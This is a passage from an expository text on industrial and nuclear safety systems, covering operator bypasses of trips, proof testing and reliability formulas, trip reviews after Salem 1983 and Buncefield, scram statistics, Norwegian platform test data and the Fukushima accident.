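Operators can also defeat a safety system that has already started. At about 4 am on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor scrammed within seconds. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open, and cooling water drained from the reactor system. A light in the control room went out when the valve received its signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed.

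About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and injected water at roughly 1,000 gallons per minute. The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure. It was rising because steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into the tank. The operators had been strongly warned in training against letting the pressuriser fill, so within a few minutes they shut off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons per minute. The core overheated, and about half of it melted.

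More than 100 alarms had sounded in the first few minutes, many of them unimportant. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have remained a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It put much of the blame on their training and the design of the control room. Within weeks the NRC instructed plants of this type to keep the emergency cooling running until specified conditions were met, such as the water being at least 50 °F below its boiling point. Operators could still override the system, but they first had to check a measurement that would have revealed the mistake made in the accident.

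The plant also had an ordinary forgotten bypass. Two valves that should have been open were closed, probably since a test two days earlier, and blocked the backup water supply to the steam generators. The operators discovered this after eight minutes. The commission did not think the delay had much effect on the outcome.

### How much the Chernobyl bypasses mattered

Early accounts of the Chernobyl disaster of 26 April 1986 focused on disabled safety systems. The crew of reactor 4 were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. For the test, they isolated the emergency core cooling system and blocked the trip that would have shut down the reactor when both turbines stopped. They also interfered with trips on the level and pressure in the steam drums, which separate steam from water.

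In 1986 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, relied on Soviet information and blamed the Chernobyl accident mostly on the operators. Its second report, INSAG-7 (1992), revised that view considerably. It found that isolating the emergency cooling and changing the steam-drum trips had not contributed to the start or scale of the accident, and that blocking the turbine trip had not broken the plant's rules.

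INSAG-7 gave much more weight to the design of the reactor. When cooling water turned to steam, the power tended to rise. The control rods also had graphite sections at their lower ends. When an almost fully withdrawn rod began to move into the core, its graphite displaced water at the bottom, which increased the reaction there for a few seconds. At 1:23 am the crew pressed the scram button with nearly all the rods withdrawn, and the power surged. The turbine trip would have driven in the same rods, so leaving it on probably would not have saved the reactor.

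The Chernobyl operators did break an important limit. The rules required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core, and by the time of the test they had about eight. But no trip enforced this limit, and the instruments did not show the rod equivalent clearly or continuously. The crew had been told that the limit was mainly for keeping the power even across the core, and did not know that falling below it could make a scram dangerous. INSAG-7 still criticised them for departing from the test plan and running at such low power. Despite its reputation, Chernobyl is a better example of a vital limit without a trip than of the harm done by bypasses.

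### How common defeat is

Accident reports cannot show how often people bypass a safeguard without an accident. The best-known survey of bypassing is *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a study of factory machines published in 2006 by the federation of German accident insurers, then called HVBG. It estimated that workers defeated about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, such as guards and door switches, some permanently and some from time to time. It attributed about a quarter of the accidents on these machines to defeated devices.

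These figures are informed guesses from questionnaires, and they don't apply directly to chemical plants. A machine operator may have to open the same guard many times a shift and can sometimes defeat its switch with a magnet or a piece of tape, whereas a trip on a reactor vessel may not get in anyone's way for years. The survey is better evidence about motive. Workers mostly defeated guards that slowed them down or blocked their view of the work.

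Operators in the plant accidents had similar motives for bypassing safeguards. In Rotterdam and Institute, the limit did not fit the work, or the operators believed that it did not. At Gramercy, every stop caused problems in the process. Bayer's staff at Institute were trying to resume production while stocks of methomyl were running low, although managers had set no deadline. Distrust of instruments probably played a part in Rotterdam. Each spurious trip or false alarm adds to such distrust, much as frequent trivial approval requests lead people to approve an AI agent's actions without checking them.

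### Enforcing the limit or changing it

One response is to make bypasses harder. Marsh argues from the Rotterdam fire that nobody should disable a safety-critical trip except for maintenance or testing, even when the trip is inconvenient. AIChE is less strict and accepts that some start-ups need a bypass, but prefers that the bypass have a timer.

Regulators can also act before an accident. In December 2022 the Dutch province of South Holland threatened a tank storage company with penalty payments for disabling safety-critical equipment, and it rejected the company's objection the following June, according to Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Beslissing op bezwaar van Koole Tankstorage Botlek BV* (2023).

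Enforcing the five-minute limit was right. The operators sincerely objected to it, but the later study showed that they were wrong, and a longer limit would have given a dry furnace more time to overheat. When the refinery installed the timer, it could have removed the old switches at little cost and studied the timing with the operators present, instead of waiting until after the fire to do the study.

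Keys and passwords would have helped less at the other plants. They restrict a bypass to senior people, who are often under the most pressure to keep the plant running. The supervisor in Gramercy was authorized to operate the bypass switches and was following company policy. An MSHA inspection of the plant had been under way for two weeks when it exploded. In Institute, supervisors gave their own access to others.

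Enforcement would also have left Bayer with a heater that could not reach the temperature its interlock required. Staff would then have had to break the rule or leave the unit shut down. The company needed a stronger heater, or tests of whether a lower minimum temperature was safe. Kaiser's problem was harder, because its slurry did set solid. Backup power for the pumps, or a way to drain the vessels quickly, might have limited the consequences of a shutdown enough for a supervisor to accept one.

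ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, includes a form, based on the German insurers' work, that helps designers find such conflicts in advance. The designer lists every task, including cleaning and fault-finding, and records whether a worker can do it with the guard in place and how much easier it would be without the guard. If a task is impossible with the guard in place, a redesign is needed, because somebody will eventually defeat the guard to do it.

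A running plant can use its bypass log for the same purpose. If operators bypass the same interlock at every start-up, engineers should check whether its limit is achievable and correct. If it isn't, they should revise it through the plant's usual management-of-change process. If the limit is sound, the bypass needs a lock or a timer, and the operators should see the analysis behind the limit. This works only if bypasses are logged, which they were not in Rotterdam. A company that punishes every recorded bypass may therefore lose the information it needs to fix the limit.

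## Testing the safety system and reviewing every trip

A bypass log covers only the safeguards that people switch off on purpose. If a feed valve has rusted open, nobody makes an entry, and the plant runs normally until the valve has to close. Plant staff look for such faults by testing the safety system before it is needed. They also examine the records after a trip to check that everything worked as designed.

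### What a proof test exercises

*Proof testing* (Green, 2016) defines a proof test as a periodic test to detect dangerous hidden failures in a safety system. The quickest test on the example tank takes a few minutes. A technician disconnects the thermometer, feeds in the electrical signal for 100 °C, and checks that the logic unit cuts the current to the feed valve. This tests the logic unit, which is usually the most reliable part. It doesn't test the thermometer, whose probe may have a crust on it, or the valve, if the technician has bypassed it to save the batch.

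In a fuller test, the technician puts the probe in a bath at 100 °C, lets the valve close on flowing liquid, times it, and checks whether it leaks when shut. *Proof testing*, an unsigned guide on an instrument engineers' forum, recommends such end-to-end tests at suitable intervals, under the conditions expected at a trip. A valve that closes easily in an empty pipe may stall against full flow. Since nobody would overheat a full tank to test its trip, technicians usually test the function in overlapping parts.

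The earlier formula, PFD = λT/2, assumed that every test finds every fault. If a test can find only a share c of the hidden faults, the rest stay in place until a more thorough test or a replacement after a longer time L:

PFD = cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2

Here are the results for the valve from the earlier example, with λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a replacement every ten years:

| Testing | Average PFD | SIL |
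|---|---|---|
| Full test every year | 0.0088 | 2 |
| Test that finds 80% of faults, every year | 0.025 | 1 |
| The same 80% test every month | 0.018 | 1 |
| The 80% test every month and a full test every two years | 0.0041 | 2 |

One common partial test moves a valve a short way and back while the plant is running. This shows that the valve is not stuck, but not that it can close fully or seal. Repeating a partial test twelve times as often helps little, because it misses the same faults each time.

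Testing can also cause faults. If one test in a hundred leaves the function disabled until the next test, the function is unavailable 1% of the time, however long the interval between tests. That adds 0.01 to the PFD, more than the valve's own 0.0088.

### As-found readings

A device's as-found condition is its condition before anyone touches it. The pressure trip in the earlier example was set at 113.6 bar, with an allowance of 0.8 bar for drift between calibrations. Each year a technician raises the pressure on the gauge until the trip acts, records the true pressure, and resets the gauge.

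| Year | True pressure when the trip acted | Drift since the last reset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113.7 bar | 0.1 bar |
| 2 | 113.9 bar | 0.3 bar |
| 3 | 114.2 bar | 0.6 bar |
| 4 | 114.6 bar | 1.0 bar |

The trip still acts below the 115 bar used in the safety analysis, so a simple pass-or-fail record would show four passes. But the drift is growing and now exceeds its allowance. Engineers could replace the gauge, calibrate it more often, or recalculate the setting with the larger error, which would lower the setting to just under 113.5 bar. A technician destroys the evidence of a problem by adjusting the gauge before writing down 113.6 bar, or by oiling a sticky valve before timing it.

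### Reconstructing a trip

A real trip is a better test than most, because it happens under real conditions. To learn from it, reviewers need records with accurate times, from clocks that agree with one another. Suppose that the example tank loses its cooling water and trips, leaving this record:

| Time after cooling stopped | Entry |
|---|---|
| 0 min 0 s | Cooling-water flow falls to zero |
| 7 min 33 s | High-temperature alarm sounds |
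| 11 min 9 s | Safety thermometer reads 100 °C |
| 11 min 10 s | Logic unit cuts the current to the feed valve |
| 11 min 50 s | Switch on the feed valve shows it closed |

The trip prevented an accident, and the operators may well want to restart once the water is back, but the valve took 40 seconds to close instead of 4. The feed had to stop by 12 minutes 21 seconds, so the delay cut the margin from the planned 67 seconds to 31. A record of the command alone would not have shown the delay, much as the valve light misled the operators at Three Mile Island.

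The reviewers therefore have to explain both the lost cooling and the slow valve before anyone restarts the tank. If they cannot explain one of them, the cautious choice is to keep the tank shut down, since the fault may still be there.

### Counting the demands

Trip records also show how often demands actually occur. Suppose the hazard study assumed one demand in ten years for the example tank, and the tank trips twice in the first three. If the assumption were right, the chance of two or more demands in three years would be about 4%. At the observed rate, and with the tank's total PFD of 0.018, the expected time between accidents falls from about 560 years to about 83.

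Successful trips are much weaker evidence that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is right. Showing with 95% confidence that a function fails on no more than 1.8% of demands takes about 165 demands in a row without a failure. At one demand every ten years, that would take 1,650 years. Companies therefore pool failure data from many devices and sites. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* refers companies to international standards for collecting this data. NRC staff used failures reported by American reactors to calculate how often plants should test the circuit breakers that trip the reactor.

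### Duties after a limit violation

The US rule on technical specifications for reactors, 10 CFR 50.36, prescribes part of the review. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the company must shut it down and notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, then review the event and record the cause and the basis for its corrective action. The reactor may not operate again until the Commission authorises it.

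The rule is less strict if an automatic safety system does not work as required but the reactor stays within its safety limits. The company must take "appropriate action", which may include a shutdown. It must still notify the NRC, review the matter and record the results, but this part of the rule does not require the NRC's permission to restart. For a power reactor, the company must keep the records for three years after submitting its event report.

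That is an odd place to draw the line, because a failed automatic trip can be a more serious warning than a brief, well-understood excursion past a limit. The failure may cause no harm only because an operator acted in time. The NRC can still impose conditions on a restart, as it did at Salem.

American chemical plants under OSHA's process safety rule must begin investigating within 48 hours if an incident caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. The company itself decides when to restart.

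The NRC's September 2026 proposal would change the reporting of non-emergency events and cut routine reporting and record-keeping, according to Hale. In a letter that month, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its many changes on safety and independent oversight. Cutting routine reports need not weaken trip reviews, as long as plants still report protection failures and keep records of them.

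### Salem, 1983

The Salem plant in New Jersey has two Westinghouse reactors. At each one, the mechanisms holding up the control rods got their power through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either breaker would drop the rods. Each breaker had an undervoltage attachment, a coil that held a latch in place. When the protection system cut the coil's voltage, the latch was supposed to release a lever that opened the breaker. A second device, the shunt trip, opened the breaker when energized, but only the manual trip switch could energize it.

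A breaker at Unit 2 had already failed a test in August 1982. On 6 January 1983 one of the two breakers at Unit 2 failed to open in a real trip, and the company blamed dirt and corrosion. Staff then cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the attachments at Unit 1, with a Westinghouse representative supervising. Both breakers worked during trips on 20 February.

On 22 February, Unit 1 lost an electrical supply and could no longer control the water to its steam generators. About 20 seconds later, the water level was low enough to trigger an automatic trip signal, but neither breaker opened. At about the same moment, the operators, who had been assessing the plant since the electrical fault, decided to trip the reactor by hand. One of them pulled the handle off the trip switch and had to put it back before the switch would work.

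Because the manual trip came so close to the automatic signal, the crew saw the shutdown they expected. They cleared the panel that displayed the first trip signal without noting what it showed. The company reviewed the trip but had no formal procedure for doing so, and the reactor went back into operation without anyone noticing that the automatic trip had failed.

On 25 February the water level fell too low again while operators were controlling it by hand, and again neither breaker opened. The operators spent 20 to 30 seconds checking their instruments before they tripped the reactor. They needed about 30 minutes to recognise that the protection system had failed. The next day, after questions from NRC inspectors, the company re-examined the computer printout from 22 February and found the first failure. Dircks (1983) gives this sequence in *Salem Restart Evaluation*.

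The reactor was at low power both times, and neither event caused damage, according to *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*. The NRC staff thought the operators had responded reasonably, given their training. The operators did not fully understand the panel that displayed trip signals, and they doubted its reliability because of problems with neighbouring panels and, earlier, with one of its own indicators.

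### Why the breakers stuck

The undervoltage attachment was electrically fail-safe, since a loss of power should have opened the breaker, but the latch could still stick. The NRC staff concluded that the main cause was excessive wear, accelerated by poor lubrication and maintenance. Dust and frequent operation had probably contributed. The breakers had received no preventive maintenance since installation. The company had also classed the January work as unrelated to safety, so no quality inspector reviewed it.

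Westinghouse ruled out faults in design and manufacture. The NRC's consultant was less sure, because the latches on the original attachments appeared to lack the hand-smoothing that Westinghouse had introduced in 1973. Nobody could fully determine what part friction played. After the second failure, staff had lubricated and exercised the attachment before sending it to Westinghouse, which could have hidden the fault.

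Staff opened each breaker every week with the shunt trip, but tested it through its undervoltage attachment only once every two months. The weekly openings added wear and tested only the manual path, not the automatic one.

Before allowing a restart, the NRC required new attachments and different tests. Plant staff had to test the undervoltage attachment, the shunt trip and the manual switches before each start-up, and time the breakers every month. Every six months, they had to measure the force needed to open each breaker. If the attachment could not supply at least twice that force, they had to notify the NRC before correcting anything. These measurements can reveal wear in a breaker that still passes an ordinary test.

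### Reviewing trips after Salem

Salem's new procedure required two qualified supervisors to review each trip. They had to record the plant's condition before the trip, any equipment out of service, and any alarms that were unexpected or missing. They also had to attach the computer's sequence of events and the control-room charts, and interview the staff involved.

The operations manager could authorise a restart if the cause was clear and all the equipment had worked as designed. Otherwise, a review committee had to investigate and the plant's general manager would decide. Under this procedure, the restart decision after the failure on 22 February would have gone to the general manager if the reviewers had read the printout correctly.

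In July 1983 the NRC issued Generic Letter 83-28, which required actions at other plants based on the lessons from Salem, according to NRC's *Issue 75 generic implications ATWS events Salem nuclear plant*. The letter covered reviews after trips, the classification of safety equipment, and testing after maintenance. Salem also led to a change in the breakers, which the NRC describes as a second way to trip them, using the shunt coil.

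### The 1984 rule

American nuclear regulators had worried since the mid-1960s about an anticipated transient without scram, or ATWS. This is an ordinary disturbance, such as a loss of feedwater, that becomes dangerous because the reactor does not shut down. Regulators and the industry exchanged studies through the 1970s without settling what to do, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* recounts. Dircks's *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)* asked the commissioners in July 1983 to approve a rule, and the NRC adopted 10 CFR 50.62 the following year.

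The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* sets different requirements for different designs:

| Reactor | Required in addition to the normal trip system |
|---|---|
| All pressurised-water reactors | Automatic start of backup feedwater and automatic turbine trip |
| Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox designs | Also a second, diverse scram system |
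| Boiling-water reactors | A diverse means of inserting the rods, injection of a boron solution, and automatic shutdown of the recirculation pumps |

The feedwater and turbine equipment may share a sensor with the normal trip system, but must differ from it from the sensor's output onwards. At Westinghouse plants such as Salem, this extra equipment limits the consequences of a failed scram, and the rule does not require a second scram system. In the worst case analysed for Salem, tripping the turbine within about a minute and a half would keep the pressure within design limits even if the rods stayed up.

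The NRC's task force had recommended a diverse scram system for Westinghouse reactors. At a meeting recorded by the NRC, W. Kerr asked how this would address a failure caused by poor maintenance and management. It was a good question, because the same staff would have to maintain the second system. But a second system with different parts might still have dropped the rods on 22 February, when the company did not know its maintenance had failed.

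A later NRC review found that the rule had reduced the risk at a reasonable cost, though the reliability of trip systems remained uncertain. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls the rule "too little, too late", arguing that other measures had already reduced the hazard.

### Buncefield, 2005

At the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, a test left a safety switch unable to work. Tank 912, which held up to six million litres of petrol, had a gauge that displayed the fuel level in the control room and could set off three alarms. A separate switch near the top was meant to sound an alarm and close the incoming pipelines if the level rose too high.

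The tank's floating lid triggered the switch by lifting a hanging weight. Raising a test lever imitated this, and returning the lever to the horizontal made the switch ready again. The lever could also sit below the horizontal, a position meant for tanks where the switch had to detect a low level. On Tank 912 that position disabled the switch. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the 2011 report of Britain's safety and environmental regulators, explains that a padlock should have held the lever horizontal. The installers thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering and did not fit it. After tests, staff left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

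A technician could therefore raise the lever, hear the alarm and record a pass, but leave the switch inoperative. According to IChemE, Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, maintenance tests indicated that the switch worked, but operating staff said it did not.

The gauge was also unreliable, sticking 14 times between the end of August and the accident. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called in the contractor. Howard (2013) points out in *The Buncefield Incident* that the gauge was working whenever the engineer left, but it kept sticking after each visit. Staff did not record the faults consistently, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

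At 3:05 am on Sunday 11 December 2005, the gauge stuck while the tank was filling. The reading stayed below all three alarm settings, and the switch did not respond. Petrol was overflowing by 5:37. A white vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across, and drivers and passers-by alerted the staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, starting a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion and fire injured more than 40 people but killed nobody. Courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

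Demand records could also have exposed how supervisors used the alarms to control filling and, when storage was short, sometimes let the level pass even the highest of the three. The depot had no procedure for reporting or investigating this. Outside auditors checked whether the depot had management systems but not whether anyone used them.

The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal. This is a better remedy than another instruction about the padlock because it removes the dangerous position.

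### When the first failure is the accident

The gauge's reading had stuck fourteen times, so the depot had ample opportunity to replace it. The switch was harder to check because testing the alarm circuit could not show that the lever was safe afterwards. If staff had understood what the lever did, they could have found the fault by inspecting it after each test.

Salem had a second chance to investigate because the manual trip worked. At Unit 2 in January, one breaker had failed but the other worked, so the failure was only a maintenance problem. Backup equipment gives a company time to investigate a failure, but only if someone notices that the backup was needed. At Buncefield the gauge and the switch failed on the same night, and there was no other automatic protection to prevent the overflow.

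Review can find a drifting gauge, a worn latch or a demand rate that was wrong from the start, but it cannot prevent an accident that happens the first time a fault appears. In those cases, the limit and the equipment have to be right before the plant starts, and the people who choose them may not know enough to get them right. The Competent Authority concluded that nobody could reasonably have anticipated the severity of the Buncefield explosion from what was known at the time.

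## How well the limits have worked

A single plant trips too rarely to show how well its safety system works, so the evidence has to come from whole industries. Operators of American reactors report scrams to the regulator, and operators of Norwegian oil and gas platforms report safety test results. For chemical plants on land, most of the public evidence comes from accidents.

### Reactor scrams

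The NRC judges each American reactor partly by its unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours. A reactor is critical while its chain reaction sustains itself, and 7,000 hours is about 80% of a year. The measure covers both automatic and manual scrams. A reactor with more than three scrams per 7,000 critical hours gets extra inspections.

*Operating Reactor Scrams*, a log that the community website NukeWorker compiles from NRC notices, lists 779 scrams at 103 reactors between January 2011 and 10 November 2026. The log gives only counts, so the rates below are estimates. They assume that about 100 reactors were in service in 2013 and 93 in the later years, and that the reactors ran 92% of the time.

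| Period | Scrams | Estimated rate per 7,000 critical hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, the highest year | 69 | 0.6 |
| 2021–2025, yearly average | 41 | 0.4 |
| 2026, to 10 November | 19 | 0.2 |

A rate of 41 scrams a year would give about 35 by 10 November. Chance alone would produce a count as low as 19 by that date in fewer than one year in a hundred, so the drop in 2026 is probably real, but one year is not enough to establish a trend.

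The longer decline began in the 1980s. An NRC chart shows automatic scrams falling steeply over about twenty years, to roughly 50 in fiscal year 2007 across about 104 reactors. NukeWorker's log lists 464 automatic scrams since 2011, or about 29 a year.

Johnson and Ma (2023) of Idaho National Laboratory, which analyses operating data for the NRC, sorted the trips by cause in *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*. They counted 46 events in 2020, 42 in 2021 and 41 in 2022. The number of trips may be slightly lower, because one trip can fall into two categories. In 34 of the 41 events in 2022, the fault did not directly affect the systems that remove heat after a shutdown. The other seven were five losses of the main feedwater supply and two losses of the condenser, which normally takes the reactor's heat away.

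A scram occurs when a plant condition requires it or when the safety system trips spuriously, so a falling count mainly shows that plants run more steadily, not that their trip settings are right. A plant could lower its count by loosening a setting, though the licence makes that difficult. Counting scrams also requires judgement in borderline cases. The NRC acknowledges that some reports leave it unclear whether the reactor was critical or how far ahead the staff had planned the shutdown.

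### The chance that a scram fails

If all 464 automatic scrams since 2011 worked as designed, the 95% confidence test applied earlier to the example tank would put their failure rate at no more than about 0.65%. That would support a claim of SIL 2 but nothing higher.

Reactor protection systems are almost certainly much better than that, but nobody can prove it by counting scrams. Analysts instead collect failures of individual parts, such as sensors, relays and breakers, and combine them in a fault tree, a diagram of which combinations of failures would make the whole system fail. Eide, Calley and colleagues did this for American Westinghouse reactors in *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Unavailability, 1984–1995*, using failures recorded in an industry equipment database and the plants' own event reports. They estimated about 20 failures in a million demands without help from the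 operators, and about 5 in a million if the operators could also trip the reactor by hand. The manual trip improves the figure only about fourfold, partly because it relies on the same breakers and control rods.

Companion volumes, all titled *Reliability Study*, cover the other main American designs. Eide, Beck and colleagues (1999) studied General Electric reactors over the same years. Two 2001 volumes by Wierman, Beck and colleagues extended the period to 1998, one on Combustion Engineering reactors and the other on Babcock & Wilcox reactors.

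Confirming a figure of 2 in 100,000 directly would take about 150,000 scrams without a failure, or about 5,000 years at the current rate. The estimate therefore depends on the fault tree being complete and on the allowance for common-cause failures, which dominated the two-valve calculation earlier. It also depends on which years are counted. The Westinghouse data begin in 1984, the year after both breakers at Salem failed to open on two automatic signals within four days. Leaving Salem out is defensible because the NRC had ordered changes to the breakers, but it was also the best evidence that a fault nobody had modelled could defeat the whole system.

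Newer, digital equipment is harder to assess. Eide (2016), in *Review and Update of I&C Component Reliability*, derived failure rates for digital parts of Westinghouse protection systems from American plant records for 1998 to 2015. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, still found the reliability of digital systems difficult to quantify, because plants have limited experience with them and do not classify their failures consistently.

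### Safety tests on Norwegian platforms

Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, publishes probably the most useful public record of safety equipment in the process industries (Havtil, 2026). Every operator of a production facility on the Norwegian continental shelf reports how many of its routine tests of this equipment failed. The table shows some of the results. The percentages are averages across facilities, so a platform with ten tests counts as much as one with a thousand.

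| Equipment | Facilities | Average tests per facility, 2025 | Failed, 2025 | Failed, long-run average | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 73 | 452 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Gas detectors | 73 | 238 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Riser shutdown valves, closing | 70 | 12 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Blowdown valves | 65 | 50 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Deluge valves | 73 | 27 | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1% |
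| Downhole safety valves | 85 | 86 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Pressure relief valves | 71 | 71 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 4% |

Riser shutdown valves cut a platform off from the pipelines that rise to it from the seabed. Blowdown valves release gas from the equipment so it cannot feed a fire, deluge valves start the water sprays, and downhole valves close a well below the surface. The long-run averages cover 2005 to 2025, except those for riser valves, which start in 2007.

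Valves fail several times as often as detectors. The valve in the earlier reliability calculations had a 1.75% chance of a hidden fault just before its yearly test, close to the riser valves' long-run average of 2.0%. If we halve the test failure rate, as in those calculations, a riser valve that fails 1.3% of its tests would fail on about 0.65% of demands.

Results varied widely between facilities. Downhole valves met the norm on average in 2025, but 26 of the 85 facilities did not. A single year of riser valve tests is very weak evidence about one platform, because one failure in 12 tests is already a failure rate of 8%. In the more informative long-run figures, 30 of the 70 facilities were outside the norm for closing.

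A test result shows only that one device worked when it was tested. It excludes time in bypass, and it cannot show whether the trip setting was right or whether the detector, logic and valve would have worked together quickly enough. *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas* (Vinnem, 2025) reports that the data also come from the companies, partly on a voluntary basis. Staff who know the date of a test can exercise a stiff valve beforehand. Good results also depend on maintenance that some companies are postponing. Havtil found that the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed facilities had nearly doubled in a year, and that several facilities were behind on safety-critical work.

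Havtil also counts near-misses that could have led to a major accident, such as gas leaks and loss of control over a well. These fell from a peak of 120 in 2002 to 32 in 2025, but most of the improvement came before 2013. Better safety equipment cannot explain all of the decline, since many of these events happen before any trip acts. The counts are evidence about how the industry manages its plants as a whole.

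### Why accident reports cannot give a failure rate

At 12:29 pm on 29 December 2025, protective equipment disconnected the main generator of an American nuclear unit running at full power, and the reactor shut down automatically. The operators started the backup feedwater pumps by hand before an expected automatic start, and everything responded normally. The event is public only because the plant had to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which published the notice in its *Event Notification Report for December 31, 2025* (2025).

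A chemical plant in the same position would usually not report the trip publicly. The American Petroleum Institute's standard API RP 754 does include a way to count successful trips. It sorts process safety events into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 cover releases, ranked by severity, and companies report these publicly. Tier 3 includes demands on safety systems and excursions beyond safe operating limits, and Tier 4 covers management problems such as overdue inspections. Companies use Tiers 3 and 4 internally, so there is no public total of demands for refineries or chemical plants.

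The API doesn't ask plants to publish their excursion counts because plants set their limits differently, so one with cautious limits would record more excursions than a careless one. Publishing the counts would also give managers a motive to loosen limits or stop recording excursions. The drawback is that outsiders see the releases but not the trips that prevented other releases.

Accident reports cannot show how often safety functions work, because they leave out the accidents that were prevented. Suppose that an industry's safety functions are needed 1,000 times a year and have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01. About 990 of those demands end in a shutdown and ten end in accidents, so investigators write ten reports. If better equipment lowers the PFD to 0.001, they write one. Every report in both cases describes a failed safety function, so someone who read only the reports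 would conclude that safety functions never work.

The accidents in earlier sections are subject to the same bias. They show how protection fails, so a company can check its own plant for the same weaknesses, but they do not show how often it fails.

### Thirty-four control system incidents

The figures that engineers quote most often about causes come from a British booklet, HSE's *Out of control* (2003). It describes 12 incidents in detail and summarises 22 more. For each of the 34, HSE identified the stage of the control system's life at which the primary cause arose. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) lists the percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of incidents:

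| Stage of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

By this count, 22 of the 34 systems went into service with their most important fault already present. This is a good reason to review specifications and control changes, and it fits the plant accidents described earlier. Bayer's unreachable minimum temperature, for example, was a specification problem that followed a change.

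The percentages are much less reliable than their fame suggests. HSE chose the 34 incidents as case studies, not as a random sample. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share for specification could lie anywhere between about 29% and 61%. The incidents come from a range of industries and include crushed and amputated limbs, a microwave injury, an acid spill and a listing drilling rig. The 2003 edition kept the 1995 analysis unchanged. HSE maintains that the lessons still apply. That is plausible for the advice but doubtful for the exact shares, because programmable systems have since become far more common and easier to alter.

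Choosing one primary cause takes judgement. In hindsight, an investigator can nearly always find some requirement that would have prevented the accident, and can then blame the specification for lacking it.

No later study has properly repeated the work. The trade magazine Operations Engineer reported on another HSE analysis, which covered around 100 serious incidents but grouped the causes differently. Steve Shaw, the HSE inspector who presented the analysis, led with the finding that every incident had more than one cause. If so, any table that lists a single cause per incident leaves out many of the causes.

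### Fukushima, 2011

A trip can also work correctly without preventing an accident. When a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan at 2:46 pm on 11 March 2011, three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant were running. Ground-motion sensors tripped all three, and the control rods went in fully. The earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed.

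The fuel still gave off heat, as it does after any scram. A standard approximation for this heat, as a fraction of full power, is

P/P₀ = 0.0622 × (t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2))

where t is the number of seconds since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, also in seconds. For a reactor the size of Unit 1, which produced 1,380 megawatts of heat, a year of running gives:

| Time since scram | Share of full power | Heat |
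|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6% | 83 MW |
| 1 hour | 1% | 14 MW |
| 1 day | 0.4% | 6 MW |
| 1 week | 0.2% | 3 MW |

Fourteen megawatts can boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour, so the safe state depended on pumps, valves and electricity for days after the trip.

About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded the site, most of which stood 10 metres above the sea. The plant's protection was designed for a wave of about 6 metres. In 2008 the company had made a trial calculation that gave a wave height of up to 15.7 metres, but it had not acted on the result. The water disabled the diesel generators serving the three reactors, along with much of the switchgear, and Units 1 and 2 also lost their batteries.

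Unit 1 had a cooling system that needed no pumps. Steam rose into pipes inside a tank of water, condensed, and ran back to the reactor. The operators had been switching the system on and off because it cooled the reactor faster than their procedure's limit of 55 °C per hour, and it was off when the wave arrived. The system also had logic to detect a broken pipe and close the isolation valves. As its power failed, the logic signalled the valves to close, as it would for a real break. Closing them is the safe response to a leaking pipe, but it was the wrong response for a hot reactor with no other cooling.

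The core of Unit 1 began to melt that evening. Steam-driven pumps kept Units 2 and 3 cool for longer, but their cores also melted within about three days. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel blew apart several reactor buildings.

At the Fukushima Daini plant, about 12 kilometres to the south, four more reactors shut down automatically in the same earthquake. The tsunami also knocked out most of their cooling. But one outside power line survived, workers laid about nine kilometres of temporary cable to bring pumps back into service, and none of the four cores melted.

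A scram log would record all seven reactors as successes. Statistics on backup power are more informative about this danger, though they cover only more ordinary events. Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024) notes that losing the grid can account for most of the risk from internal causes at some American plants. Such losses became significantly rarer between 2013 and 2022, according to Johnson and Ma. Idaho National Laboratory found no significant trend over the latest ten years in the chance that emergency power systems at 93 American reactors fail to start. These figures come mostly from generators that failed one at a time. A flood that reaches every generator at once causes a common-cause failure, which decades of good starting records cannot rule out.

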